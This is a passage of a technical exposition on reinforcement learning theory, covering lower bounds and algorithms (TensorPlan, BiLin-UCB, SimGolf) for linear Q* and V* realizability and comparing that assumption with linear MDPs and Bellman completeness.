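The claim is that $Q_h^* = w^* \cdot \phi$ at every step, which means

$$Q_h^*(\bar a, b) = p(a,b)\; v(b)\cdot v(a^*) \ \text{ for } b \neq a, \qquad Q_h^*(\bar a, a) = \tfrac18.$$

At f, the formula gives 0 for action 1 and −1 for the others. These are the true values, since the best continuation from f is worth 0. For the ordinary states, we work backwards from step H, where the claim holds by the definition of the rewards.

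Suppose it holds at step h + 1, and take a state $\bar b$ with b ≠ a*. Since v(a*) has length 1, action a* is worth p(b,a*), which is at least 1/6. The state's own action is worth 1/8, and any other action is worth at most ½ · 1/6 = 1/12. So a* is the best action, and

$$V_{h+1}^*(\bar b) = v(b)\cdot v(a^*) + \tfrac13.$$

Now consider step h. The actions a* and a lead from $\bar a$ to f, so their Q* is just their reward, which matches the formula. Any other action b has

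$$Q_h^*(\bar a,b) = -\tfrac13\,p(a,b) + p(a,b)\Big(v(b)\cdot v(a^*) + \tfrac13\Big) = p(a,b)\; v(b)\cdot v(a^*).$$

The negative reward cancels the constant 1/3 in the value of the next state, and what remains is linear in the features. (A display in the paper's proof has v(a₁) where v(a₂) should stand in the last inner product, but the argument is sound.)

The gap follows from the same numbers. At an ordinary state other than $\bar a^*$, the best action is worth at least 1/6 and every other action at most 1/8, a difference of at least 1/24. At $\bar a^*$, the best action is a*, worth 1/8, and the others are worth at most 1/12, so the difference is again at least 1/24. At f the gap is 1.

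### The learner must guess a* or survive

Before the last step, the rewards and transition probabilities in the table's last two rows are the same in all m MDPs. The learner can therefore get information about a* only by taking a* at some other state or by reaching step H in an ordinary state. In the second case the reward is $p(a,b)\,v(b)\cdot v(a^*)$, which depends on a* through the inner product of v(b) and v(a*).

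Reaching step H takes H − 1 moves, each of which succeeds with probability at most 1/2, so a learner reaches it at least once in n episodes with probability at most $n/2^{H-1}$. The learner is also unlikely to guess a*, because it takes at most nH actions in those episodes. If a* was chosen at random, the learner tries it with probability at most about nH/m. With d = 8,000 and H = 50, a learner has less than one chance in 20,000 of finding out anything about a* in a million episodes.

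Wang and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing each MDP with a reference MDP that has no special action. They conclude that an online algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in min(d, H) to come within 0.05 of the optimum with probability above 0.1. The result still holds even if every state is easy to reach for someone who knows the MDP. They show this by making a* lead to a new state from which all others are reachable, which does not help a learner that never finds a*.

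The same problem is easy with a simulator. With global access, the learner can query step H directly and determine v(a*) from about d well-chosen rewards. Local access, which lets the learner restore saved states, is also enough. From any ordinary state, the learner needs at most six attempts on average to reach another ordinary state, so it can get to step H with about 6H queries and then try d actions there. An online learner, by contrast, has to start a new episode after every failure.

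### V* is linear at every state but one

Wang and colleagues assume nothing about V*, but their formulas let us check whether it is linear. Take the state features $\psi(\bar a) = (v(a), 1)$ and ψ(f) = 0, with the parameter $\theta = (v(a^*), \tfrac13)$. Then

$$\theta\cdot\psi(\bar a) = v(a)\cdot v(a^*) + \tfrac13,$$

which equals V* at f and at every ordinary state except $\bar a^*$. At $\bar a^*$ the inner product is 1, so linearity predicts 4/3, but the true value is 1/8.

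The exception is the one state whose label is the answer. No action leads there, and an episode starts there only with probability 1/m, so the learner will almost certainly never see it. Yet whether the problem fits the linear Q*/V* model with these features depends on this state. The pair (w*, θ) is not consistent, because the largest value of $w^*\cdot\phi(\bar a^*, b)$ is 1/8 rather than 4/3. If the features of the other states span the whole space, no other θ can be paired with w* either. The same holds for each of the m possible parameters, so in that case the consistent class contains none of them.

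Could a better ψ repair this? Giving every state its own indicator would make V* linear, but it would take more than m coordinates. Du and colleagues' theorem rules out any small repair. Suppose some ψ with polynomially many coordinates made V* linear at every state in all m MDPs, with parameters that are not astronomically long. BiLin-UCB would then learn these MDPs from polynomially many episodes, which contradicts the lower bound. (Shifting the rewards into the range from 0 to 1 and adding a fixed first state takes only a few extra features.)

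### Linear V*: testing candidates with products

Linear V* alone poses a different problem, because V* does not reveal which action is best. Even a learner that knows V* exactly has to try the actions at a state to see which one leads to a good next state, which can take on the order of A queries for A actions. The interesting case is therefore small A, for which Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021) give an algorithm called TensorPlan in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*. TensorPlan needs only local access to a simulator.

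Let ψ depend on the step, so that a single θ can serve all steps. If θ is the true parameter, then at every state s some action a satisfies the Bellman equation

$$r(s,a) + \theta\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a] - \psi_h(s)\big) = 0,$$

where r(s,a) is the expected reward. The learner can estimate the reward and the expected next features for each action by querying the simulator repeatedly. The equation for a given action is linear in θ, but the learner does not know which action satisfies it. TensorPlan multiplies the left-hand sides for all actions, since a product is zero exactly when at least one factor is:

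$$\prod_{a=1}^{A}\Big[r(s,a) + \theta\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a] - \psi_h(s)\big)\Big] = 0.$$

In the two-step example, the state feature is 8 at x and 3 at y, and the episode ends after step 2. The rewards at x are 0.8 and 0.2, so the test there is

$$(0.8 - 8\theta)(0.2 - 8\theta) = 0.16 - 8\theta + 64\theta^2 = 0,$$

with solutions 0.1 and 0.025, one for each action. At y the test is (0.1 − 3θ)(0.3 − 3θ) = 0, with solutions 0.033 and 0.1. Only θ = 0.1 passes both. Neither test is linear in θ, but both are linear in the vector (1, θ, θ²).

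In general, the product is linear in the tensor product of A copies of (1, θ). This vector has $(d+1)^A$ coordinates, each a product of A coordinates, one from each copy. The algorithm uses this vector as follows.

1. Among the candidates that pass all recorded tests, choose the θ that predicts the highest value for the starting state.
2. Follow this candidate through simulated episodes. At each state, estimate all A factors and take the action whose factor is closest to zero.
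3. If no factor is close enough to zero at some state, record the test at that state and return to line 1.
4. If enough episodes pass without a failure, stop and use this θ to choose actions.

If the estimates were exact, at most $(d+1)^A$ candidates could fail. A failed candidate satisfies all the recorded equations but not the new one, so the new equation cannot be a linear combination of the old ones. When a candidate passes, its actions satisfy the Bellman equation along its trajectory, and the sum of its predictions telescopes, as in BiLin-UCB's proof. Its policy therefore achieves about the value the candidate predicted, which is at least the optimum because line 1 chooses optimistically. This optimism also means the test only has to check that some action fits, not that it is the best one.

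The number of queries is polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$ and in the length of the parameter vector. The exponent comes from the number of coordinates in the tensor product and from the precision needed, because a product of several small errors is much smaller than any one of them. If a candidate is off by 0.1 for each of five actions, the product is only 0.00001. Each additional action multiplies the largest term of the bound by about $144\,d^2H^4/\delta^2$, which is 144 million when d = H = 10 and δ = 1.

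Weisz and colleagues later extended TensorPlan to problems where Q* is linear, transitions are deterministic and rewards may be random, again for a fixed number of actions. When there is only one possible next state s′, the Bellman equation implies that Q*(s,a) equals the expected reward plus Q*(s′,a′) for some action a′, and TensorPlan can test this with a product over a′. If the next state is random, a different a′ may be best at each possible next state, and a product over A actions no longer covers all the cases. They left open whether linear Q* is tractable with few actions when transitions are random. They also proved that planning can require exponentially many queries when only Q* or only V* is linear, once the number of actions grows polynomially with d and H.

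### A hidden corner

Weisz, Amortila and colleagues also give a lower bound for linear V* in problems without a time limit. Their example is simple enough to check by hand. The states are the points of a grid with n coordinates, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. An action changes one coordinate by 1 or stays put. Every action costs 1/n, except that staying put is free at one hidden corner s*, all of whose coordinates are −1 or 1. The best policy takes a shortest path to s*. Since |x − y| = 1 − xy when x is −1, 0 or 1 and y is −1 or 1, the optimal value is

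$$V^*(s) = -\frac1n \sum_i |s_i - s_i^*| = -1 + \frac1n\, s\cdot s^*,$$

which is linear in ψ(s) = (1, s). There are $2^n$ corners but only 2n + 1 actions, and nothing the learner observes depends on s* until it reaches s*. It may therefore have to search a large share of the corners.

Q* is almost linear here, just as V* is in the leaking graph, and again linearity fails only at the place the learner is looking for. If action a leads from s to s′, then Q*(s,a) = −1/n + V*(s′), which is linear in φ(s,a) = (1, s′). The only exception is staying put at s*, where Q* is 0 instead of −1/n. The example does not carry over directly to episodes of H steps, because near the end of an episode all states from which s* can't be reached in time have the same value, so V* is no longer linear in these features.

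### When linear Q* is enough

Linear Q* alone is sufficient for sample-efficient learning when transitions and rewards are deterministic. Wen and Van Roy (2013) study online learning in this setting in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*. Their algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation, is suboptimal in at most dH episodes when Q* is linear in d features at each step. With d = 10 and H = 20, that is at most 200 episodes, regardless of the number of states and actions or where each episode starts.

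The algorithm keeps the set of parameters that agree with its data and takes the action with the highest value that any of them allows. After an episode, it bounds Q* at each visited pair by the observed reward plus the lowest and highest values that the remaining parameters allow for the next state. A state-action pair is known if its feature vector is a linear combination of the feature vectors of pairs whose Q* the learner has already determined. If every pair in an episode is known, the episode was optimal, because the chosen action's optimistic value is its true value and no other action can be worth more. Otherwise, the learner knows the exact value of the state after the last unknown pair, because all later pairs are known. Adding the observed reward gives the exact Q* of the unknown pair, which fixes one more direction of the parameter at that step. This can happen at most d times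 at each of the H steps.

This argument works only if a single observation gives an exact equation. In the 2020 lower bound, randomness in the last step's rewards alone is enough to make the problem exponentially hard. Wen and Van Roy found that their algorithm tolerates a little noise in practice. On an inverted pendulum with small random disturbances, it performed orders of magnitude better than least-squares value iteration, the standard backward regression. Deterministic transitions are also common in benchmarks. Ke and colleagues list CartPole, Acrobot and the MuJoCo robotics tasks, where most of the randomness is in the starting state. Their algorithm also allows random rewards, but it assumes that every policy's action-value function is linear, not just Q*.

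If transitions are random, a suboptimality gap and a simulator are enough for sample-efficient learning. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to Du, Kakade and co-authors' 2019 paper. Suppose the gap is Δ and the learner has estimated Q* at the last step to within less than Δ/2 for every state-action pair. The action with the highest estimate is then optimal at every state. At the step before, the learner can try an action, play optimally afterwards and add up the rewards. The expected value of this sum is exactly Q*, so regression has the unbiased labels it otherwise lacks, and errors do not compound from step to step. The simulator lets the learner choose state-action pairs that cover all feature directions. The number of samples is polynomial in d, H, 1/Δ and 1/ε.

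An online learner's estimates are accurate only on average over the states it visits. Its policy may still choose badly at rare states, and the labels from those states can distort the regression. Wang and colleagues show that a gap is enough online under either of two further conditions. The first limits how unevenly the loss of a policy is spread over states. For every policy π and step h, there must be a constant C with

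$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V^*(s_h) - V^\pi(s_h))^2\big] \;\le\; C\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_h) - V^\pi(s_h)]\big)^2,$$

where the state $s_h$ comes from running π. The alternative condition, hypercontractivity, concerns the features: for every vector u, the average of $(\phi\cdot u)^4$ must be at most C times the square of the average of $(\phi\cdot u)^2$. This prevents a feature direction from mattering only on rare occasions. Gaussian features satisfy it with C = 3, and uniform distributions over a hypercube satisfy it with a constant too.

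The leaking graph violates both conditions. At step H, a policy that never plays a* at ordinary states and plays action 1 at f is in an ordinary state with some probability q of at most $2^{-(H-1)}$, and it loses nothing in any other state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C must then be at least 1/q, which is more than 500 trillion for H = 50. The features are also nonzero only with probability q, so the hypercontractivity constant is at least 1/q too.

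Under either condition, Wang and colleagues' algorithm estimates Q* one step at a time, labeling each state-action pair with the rewards it collects by following its current estimates for later steps. Before using those labels, it checks whether the policy that produces them leads to feature directions that the later estimates have not covered. If so, it also uses that policy to collect data for the later step and restarts that step's regression. A potential argument like the one for BiLin-UCB bounds the number of restarts. The algorithm explores by choosing actions that spread its trials over the feature directions available at the current state. The number of episodes is therefore polynomial in 1/ε and does not depend on the number of actions, provided ε is small enough relative to Δ, 1/C, 1/d and 1/H.

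## Every state or only the reachable ones

The linear Q*/V* model requires its two equations to hold at every state, including states that no policy can reach. What happens at such states never affects the learner's reward, but the polynomial guarantee fails without this requirement. In their 2021 paper on planning with few actions, Weisz and colleagues study a weaker model in which Q* and V* need to be linear only at states reachable from the start. The learner may query a simulator before each action it takes. If there are at least $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$ actions, a learner that always comes within 0.01 of the optimum needs

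$$2^{\Omega(\min(d^{1/4},\,H^{1/2}))}$$

queries in the worst case. The bound holds even with global access and deterministic transitions. It also holds if only Q* or only V* is linear, at every state. The 2020 lower bound for linear Q* had a larger exponent, of order min(d, H), but it needed exponentially many actions.

### A search for a hidden corner

The proof uses an MDP in which the learner searches the corners of a p-dimensional cube. A corner is a list of p signs, each 1 or −1. The learner starts at the corner $c_0 = (1, \dots, 1)$ and looks for a hidden corner c*, which differs from $c_0$ in p/4 to 3p/4 places. There are p actions, and action i flips the i-th sign. An episode has up to K rounds of p steps each, where p is about $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$ and K is about H/p.

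1. The first p/4 actions of a round (rounded up) must all be different. A repeat ends the episode without reward.
2. After that, a repeat freezes the corner until the end of the round.
3. If the corner at the end of a round differs from c* in fewer than p/4 places, the learner has scored a hit. The episode ends with a random reward of 0 or 1.
4. Otherwise the next round starts from the current corner. After round K the episode ends with a random reward of 0 or 1 even without a hit.

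All other rewards are 0. Write dist(c, c′) for the number of places in which two corners differ. If the learner's rounds ended at the corners $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the final reward is 1 with probability

$$g(\mathrm{dist}(c_0,c_1)) \cdots g(\mathrm{dist}(c_{k-1},c_k)) \cdot g(\mathrm{dist}(c_k,c^*)), \qquad g(x) = 1 - \frac{x}{p} + \frac{x(x-1)}{2p^2}.$$

The function g falls from 1 at x = 0 to just under ½ at x = p. Rule 1 forces the learner to change at least p/4 signs per round, so each round multiplies the probability by less than 25/32 (about 0.78). Without this rule, a learner could stay at $c_0$ for all K rounds and use the final rewards to estimate the distance from $c_0$ to c*.

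For p = 4, the values g(0) to g(4) are 1, 0.75, 0.5625, 0.4375 and 0.375, and only an exact match is a hit. Suppose c* differs from $c_0$ in the first two signs. The best plan flips those two signs and freezes the corner, which earns the reward with probability 0.5625. If a learner flips the last two signs instead, it ends the round with all four signs wrong, and the best it can still achieve is 0.5625 · 0.375 ≈ 0.21.

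Guessing is very unlikely to work when p is large, because at most a fraction $e^{-p/8}$ of the corners are close enough to c* to be a hit. For p = 200, that is at most one in 72 billion. A learner that never scores a hit receives a nonzero reward with probability at most $(25/32)^{K+1}$, which is below $10^{-21}$ for K = 200. With global access it can query the last step directly, but it will almost certainly see a reward of 0. Until it scores a hit or receives a nonzero reward, it learns only that the corners it has tried are wrong.

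The theorem describes how the difficulty grows, but its bound is weak unless the problem is very large. With the constants in the proof, the required number of queries per action exceeds the number of features only once p reaches about 290, when there are 7 billion features.

### Values that are polynomials of the corner

Suppose the learner is partway through a round and has flipped m signs so far. Let a be the number of wrong signs it can still correct in this round, and b the number it cannot correct until the next round. At a reachable state, the best plan is to correct the a signs now and the b signs in the next round, so

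$$V^*(s) = P(s)\; g(m+a)\; g(b),$$

where P(s) is the product of the factors from completed rounds. Weisz and colleagues prove that this plan is optimal using the inequality $g(x)\,g(y) \le g(x+1)\,g(y-1)$ for x ≥ y ≥ 1 and x < p. It implies that concentrating flips in one round costs no more than spreading them out.

The numbers a and b are linear in the coordinates of c*, because two lists of n signs, c and c*, differ in $(n - c \cdot c^*)/2$ places. Since g is quadratic, V* is a polynomial of degree four in those coordinates. Every such polynomial is linear in the products of up to four coordinates, of which there are $1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4$ if we count different orders separately. These products make up the parameter θ*, and their coefficients, which depend on the state but not on c*, make up ψ(s). The number of features d is therefore about $p^4$, and it is 341 when p = 4.

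Q* is linear for a similar reason. Before the last step of a round, rewards are 0 and transitions are deterministic, so φ(s,a) can be the feature vector of the next state. At the last step, a hit ends the episode, but its average reward equals the value the formula would assign to the next state, so one linear function covers both hits and misses. The argument works only if a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, so the result does not carry over directly to problems that discount later rewards.

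### Where linearity fails

The state space can be the same for every c* only if it includes the states that would follow a hit if the episode continued. No policy reaches these states, and the formulas for Q* and V* contradict each other there.

In the state $s$ just after the learner lands exactly on c*, no sign is wrong, so $\theta^* \cdot \psi(s) = P(s)$. But rule 1 forces the learner to flip a sign, and that sign stays wrong until the next round. Every action therefore has $w^* \cdot \phi(s,a) = P(s)\,g(1)^2$. In the example with p = 4, the state value is 0.5625 and the largest action value is 0.32, so the true pair is not consistent.

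Weisz and colleagues prove the other versions of the theorem by choosing the rewards at unreachable states. If every action at those states ends the episode with reward $\theta^* \cdot \psi(s)$, V* is linear at every state but Q* is not. If the reward is $w^* \cdot \phi(s,a)$ instead, Q* is linear at every state but V* is not. As in the leaking graph, linearity fails only near the answer the learner is looking for.

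### What breaks in the learning proof

BiLin-UCB's proof uses the linearity of Q* and V* only at states that some policy visits. But the learner also imposes consistency at unreachable states, so if the true pair violates consistency at even one of them, the learner discards it before collecting any data. In the cube problem, each possible corner has its own parameter pair, which is inconsistent just after a landing on that corner. A learner given all the features would discard all these pairs.

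Suppose the learner imposes consistency only at states it has visited. The true pair then survives, but an optimistic candidate may no longer be informative. For a candidate f with parameters $w_h$ and $\theta_h$, define the mismatch

$$D_h(s) = \max_a\, w_h \cdot \phi(s,a) - \theta_h \cdot \psi(s).$$

Repeating the telescoping argument without assuming that the mismatch is zero gives

$$\theta_1 \cdot \psi(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathcal{E}_h(f,f) - \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[D_h(s_h)\big].$$

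A candidate can now predict too high a value even if all its Bellman errors are zero, as long as its policy leads to new states where the mismatch is negative. In the example with features φ(s,1) = (s, 0), φ(s,2) = (0, 1 − s) and ψ(s) = (s, 1 − s), the candidate w = θ = (1, 1) passes the test at s = 0 and s = 1. At s = ½, its state value is 1 but its best action value is ½.

The learner could instead drop θ and compute state values as $\max_a w_h \cdot \phi(s,a)$. This restores the telescoping identity, but the Bellman error then contains the average of $-D_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ as well as the inner product. In both cases the proof has to control a maximum over actions, which is not linear in w. Passing the test at d or more states no longer guarantees passing it at the next, so counting dimensions does not bound the number of bad rounds.

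In the cube problem, the candidate for a wrong corner u has no Bellman error on the way to u, because all rewards there are 0 and its predicted value stays constant. The first mismatch appears at the state just after u. Observing it rules out only the candidates for corners close to u, and the learner has to repeat the test for exponentially many others.

### What a list of reachable states is worth

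Du and colleagues' polynomial bound and the exponential lower bound are consistent because the hard problems violate the full linear Q*/V* assumption. If the learner knew which states were reachable, it could delete all the others. The remaining MDP would satisfy the full assumption, so BiLin-UCB could learn it from polynomially many episodes. Finding out which states are reachable must therefore take exponentially many queries in the worst case. In the cube problem, a list of the reachable states would reveal the answer, since the only states missing from it are those that follow a corner close to c*.

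The same reasoning separates local from global access. Deleting the unreachable states from each hard MDP makes it a linear Q*/V* model in the full sense, so a learner that receives all its states and features in advance needs only polynomially many samples. A learner with local access could never have met the deleted states or seen their features, so the exponential lower bound still applies to it. Weisz and colleagues knew of no earlier exponential separation between the two kinds of access.

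The useful part of global access here is knowing the features. BiLin-UCB plays ordinary episodes, so it does not need to jump between states. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, conclude from these lower bounds that linearity of both functions must be combined with either knowledge of the features of the whole state space or a small number of actions.

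### Few actions, and why binary choices do not help

For a fixed number A of actions, Weisz and colleagues prove that TensorPlan solves the reachable version under local access, with the same kind of query bound as when V* is linear everywhere. This holds because TensorPlan queries only states it can reach from the start, so it would behave the same way if the unreachable states did not exist. Without them, V* is linear at every state, which is all TensorPlan requires.

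TensorPlan's product over actions also shows why the mismatch is manageable when A is small. If a pair is consistent at s, then

$$\prod_{a=1}^{A} \big(w \cdot \phi(s,a) - \theta \cdot \psi(s)\big) = 0.$$

As in TensorPlan, the equation is linear in a tensor product. The product here has $(d_1+d_2)^A$ coordinates, so at most that many states in a row can each rule out a candidate that passed all earlier tests. If $d_1 + d_2 = 20$, the limit is 400 states for two actions and about 10 trillion for ten.

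TensorPlan's test drops the maximum from the Bellman equation. According to the RL Theory lecture notes *Planning under $v^*$ realizability (TensorPlan I.)*, it is an open problem whether the more natural algorithm, which keeps the maximum, would work. Dropping the maximum also means that if V* is not linear in the features, TensorPlan still does nearly as well as the best deterministic policy whose value function is linear.

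A learner with many actions might try to reduce their number by choosing each action bit by bit. With 1,024 actions, ten binary choices would replace each step. The episode would be ten times as long, but the exponent in TensorPlan's bound would fall from 1,024 to 2. However, the original features may not represent the values of the new intermediate states. After three bits, for example, 128 actions remain possible, and the intermediate state's value is the largest Q* among them, which is again a maximum of linear functions. The learner would need new features, and the lower bound rules out a general method for constructing a small enough set, because TensorPlan could use such a method to solve the cube problem with polynomially many queries.

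The table below lists the results for learners that must come within a small constant of the optimum. "Many" means at least $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$ actions.

| What is linear | Access | Actions | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* and V* at every state | episodes, all features known | any number | polynomial |
| Q* and V* at every state | local | many | exponential |
| Q* and V* at reachable states | global | many | exponential |
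| Q* and V* at reachable states | local | fixed number | polynomial |
| V* only | global | many | exponential |
| V* only | local | fixed number | polynomial |
| Q* only | global | many | exponential |
| Q* only, deterministic transitions | local | fixed number | polynomial |
| Q* only, deterministic transitions and rewards | episodes | any number | polynomial |
| Q* only, random transitions | local | fixed number | left open in 2021 |

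The results also leave open the case where the number of actions grows with d and H but stays below $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$. In this range, TensorPlan's bound is no longer polynomial and the lower bound does not apply.

### Q* alone when transitions are random

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) has since made progress on the open case in the table by adding a different condition, low coverability. It studies learners that can return to any state they have already visited, and it assumes that Q* belongs to a known class of functions, which need not be linear. Coverability is the smallest number C for which, at each step, there is a single distribution μ over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair with more than C times its probability under μ. For example, if each observation reveals which of S hidden states the environment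 is in, C is at most S times the number of actions, even if there are infinitely many observations.

Their algorithm, SimGolf, is optimistic like BiLin-UCB, but it tests candidates by their squared Bellman errors. To remove the noise from these errors, SimGolf returns to the same state, repeats the action many times and averages over the next states, whereas OPERA needs a completeness condition. SimGolf uses the same samples for all candidates. The number of episodes is polynomial in C and 1/ε, and it depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

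This does not settle the question for linear Q*, because C can be large even when Q* is linear. When transitions and the starting state are deterministic, each reachable state-action pair has a policy that visits it with certainty, so C is at least the number of reachable pairs at any one step. That number is exponential in the cube problem, so SimGolf's guarantee is consistent with the lower bound.

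### Is linearity everywhere a reasonable demand?

Weisz and colleagues find it more attractive to assume linearity only at reachable states, even though this version is tractable only with few actions. They argue that in robotics the set of reachable states often has a complicated shape, and features that represent the value functions everywhere would have to encode that shape. But few actions is also a severe restriction in robotics. An arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 2,187 actions, and TensorPlan's bound is exponential in the number of actions.

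The full assumption can also be relaxed somewhat. BiLin-UCB's proof never uses the values of Q* and V* at unreachable states, so the feature designer does not need to know what would happen there. It is enough that both functions are linear at reachable states and that the true pair is consistent at every state where the learner imposes consistency. Tabular features and indicators for groups of states with the same Q* meet the second condition automatically, because every w has a matching θ.

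The learner can also impose consistency on fewer states. Its list must include every reachable state, but it can include others as long as the true pair is consistent there. For the robot arm, a simple geometric test could remove every state in which two objects overlap, without determining exactly which of the remaining states the arm can reach.

Assuming consistency in every state is harder to justify when the features are learned. If φ and ψ are the outputs of a neural network trained on recorded episodes, the training data contain only reachable states. The network may fit Q* and V* well on those states, but nothing in the training makes the two sets of features agree elsewhere. A learner that imposed consistency on every input the network accepts could discard the true parameters.

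## How the model relates to linear, low-rank and Bellman-complete MDPs

The linear Q*/V* model needs two feature maps, φ for Q* and ψ for V*, that are consistent at every state. Most other linear assumptions in reinforcement learning use only φ. They restrict the transitions, or the functions that a Bellman update can produce, and place no separate condition on V*. Several of them imply that Q* is linear, but none implies that V* is linear in a known ψ of finite dimension. Conversely, linear Q* and V* imply none of these assumptions.

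### Linear MDPs

An MDP is linear if, for every step h, there are vectors $\mu_h(s')$ and $\eta_h$ with

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \mu_h(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \eta_h,$$

where $r_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward. The learner knows φ but not $\mu_h$ or $\eta_h$. The definition is easiest to picture when the coordinates of φ(s,a) are non-negative and add up to 1. They are then mixing weights for d fixed distributions of the next state. If φ(s,a) = (0.3, 0.7), the next state comes from the first distribution with probability 0.3 and from the second with probability 0.7. There may be billions of states, but there are only d distributions to mix.

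For any function V of the next state,

$$r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] = \phi(s,a) \cdot \Big(\eta_h + \sum_{s'} \mu_h(s')\,V(s')\Big).$$

The left-hand side is therefore linear in φ, however irregular V is. Taking $V = V_{h+1}^\pi$ shows that $Q_h^\pi$ is linear for every policy π, including the optimal one. Taking $V(s') = \max_{a'} w \cdot \phi(s',a')$ shows that a Bellman update maps every linear function to a linear function, so the class of linear functions is Bellman complete.

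Belomestny and colleagues give a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ for LSVI-UCB, an optimistic form of backward regression, where T = KH is the number of steps in K episodes. The bound implies that about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes suffice for an ε-optimal policy, a factor of $H^2$ fewer than in BiLin-UCB's guarantee for linear Q* and V*.

### A linear MDP whose V* is not linear

Let the episode last one step, let the state s be a point in the unit disc, and let there be two actions, + and −. The features and rewards are

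$$\phi(s,\pm) = (\pm s,\ 1), \qquad r(s,\pm) = \tfrac12 \pm w \cdot s,$$

where w is an unknown vector of length at most ½. The rewards are linear in φ with parameter (w, ½). Every action ends the episode, and the constant coordinate represents this transition, whose probability is always 1. So the problem is a linear MDP with three features. Its optimal value is

$$V^*(s) = \tfrac12 + |w \cdot s|,$$

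which has a kink along the line where w·s = 0.

No ψ with finitely many coordinates makes V* linear for every w. Suppose ψ had m coordinates, and take m + 1 vectors $w_i$, no two of them parallel. The m + 1 functions $\tfrac12 + |w_i \cdot s|$ would all lie in an m-dimensional space, so some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, would vanish at every s. But any term with a nonzero coefficient has a kink along the line $w_i \cdot s = 0$, and the other terms are smooth near every point of that line except the origin, so they cannot cancel the kink. The same argument works in any dimension above one. In one dimension, |ws| = |w||s|, so ψ(s) = (1, |s|) is enough.

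An infinite-dimensional ψ does exist. If s has length r and angle α, expanding |cos| in a Fourier series gives |w·s| as a sum of the functions r cos 2kα and r sin 2kα, with coefficients that fall like $1/k^2$. The squared lengths of the features must then fall more slowly than $k^{-3}$ for the parameter vector to have finite length. BiLin-UCB's guarantee therefore requires more than $\varepsilon^{-10}$ episodes, by the bounds for slowly falling eigenvalues in the section on infinite-dimensional features.

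Yet the problem is easy, because with only one step each reward is an unbiased label. A learner that picks actions at random can estimate w by ordinary regression from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For longer episodes with the same features and linear transitions, LSVI-UCB's bound applies. Linear Q* and V* are therefore sufficient but not necessary for learning from few samples.

### Linear Q* and V* without linear transitions

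An example for the converse uses states with the same Q* values but different transitions. Each episode has two steps and starts in state u or v with equal probability.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | left | 0 | z | 0.5 |
| 1 | v | left | 0 | x or y, probability 1/2 each | 0.5 |
| 1 | u or v | right | 0.2 | y | 0.2 |
| 2 | x | either | 1 | end | 1 |
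| 2 | y | either | 0 | end | 0 |
| 2 | z | left | 0.5 | end | 0.5 |
| 2 | z | right | 0 | end | 0 |

States u and v have the same Q* for each action, so they can form one group, while x, y and z form one group each. As with any such aggregation, indicators for the eight group-action pairs in φ and the four groups in ψ make both Q* and V* linear, a reduction that Du and colleagues prove in general. (The rewards of u and v at step 2 can be set to 0, since neither state occurs there.)

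The transitions are not linear in φ. The pairs (u, left) and (v, left) have the same feature vector, so in a linear MDP they would lead to the same distribution of next states. Here (u, left) always leads to z, while (v, left) never does.

Bellman completeness fails too. The linear function that assigns 1 to x, 0 to y and 0.8 to going left at z has a Bellman update of 0.8 at (u, left) and ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5 at (v, left). These two pairs share a feature vector, so no linear function can give them different values. Action values are also not linear under every policy. If the policy goes right at z, for example, going left is worth 0 at u but still 0.5 at v.

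Adding a few features is not always enough to make the transitions linear. Suppose the first group has a million starting states, and going left from the i-th leads to its own successor $z_i$, a copy of z. All the copies share one group, so twelve features still represent Q* and V*. But the transition matrix now contains an identity matrix with a million rows, so any factorisation $\phi(s,a) \cdot \mu(s')$ needs at least a million coordinates.

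### Bellman completeness deals with the maximum differently

Linear Bellman completeness requires Q* to be linear in φ and, for every step h and every parameter w in the class, a vector $\mathcal{T}_h(w)$ with

$$\mathcal{T}_h(w) \cdot \phi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} w \cdot \phi(s',a') \,\big|\, s,a\big] \qquad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Under this condition, the Bellman error of a candidate $g$ with parameters $w_1, \dots, w_H$, when the learner runs the policy of f, is

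$$\mathcal{E}_h(f,g) = \big(w_h - \mathcal{T}_h(w_{h+1})\big) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[\phi(s_h,a_h)].$$

This is again an inner product of one vector for the candidate and one for the policy, so BiLin-UCB's proof still applies. Du and colleagues obtain the same rate as for linear Q* and V*, $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$. The two models handle the maximum over actions differently. In the linear Q*/V* model, consistency replaces it with θ·ψ(s'), which adds coordinates to the policy's vector. Under completeness, the maximum is part of $\mathcal{T}_h$, which may be a highly nonlinear function of w. This nonlinearity doesn't affect the proof, which requires a vector for each candidate but doesn't restrict how that vector depends on the candidate's parameters.

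The learner can therefore do without ψ. It computes each candidate's state values as $\max_a w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and only at states it has visited, so it does not need the features of the whole state space. However, adding features can break completeness, whereas linear Q*/V* MDPs and linear MDPs still satisfy their assumptions when features are added. For example, if every reward is ½ and φ(s,a) = 1, linear functions are constants and their updates are constants too. If an arbitrary function κ(s,a) is added as a second feature, completeness also requires the update of κ to be linear in 1 and κ, and in general it is not.

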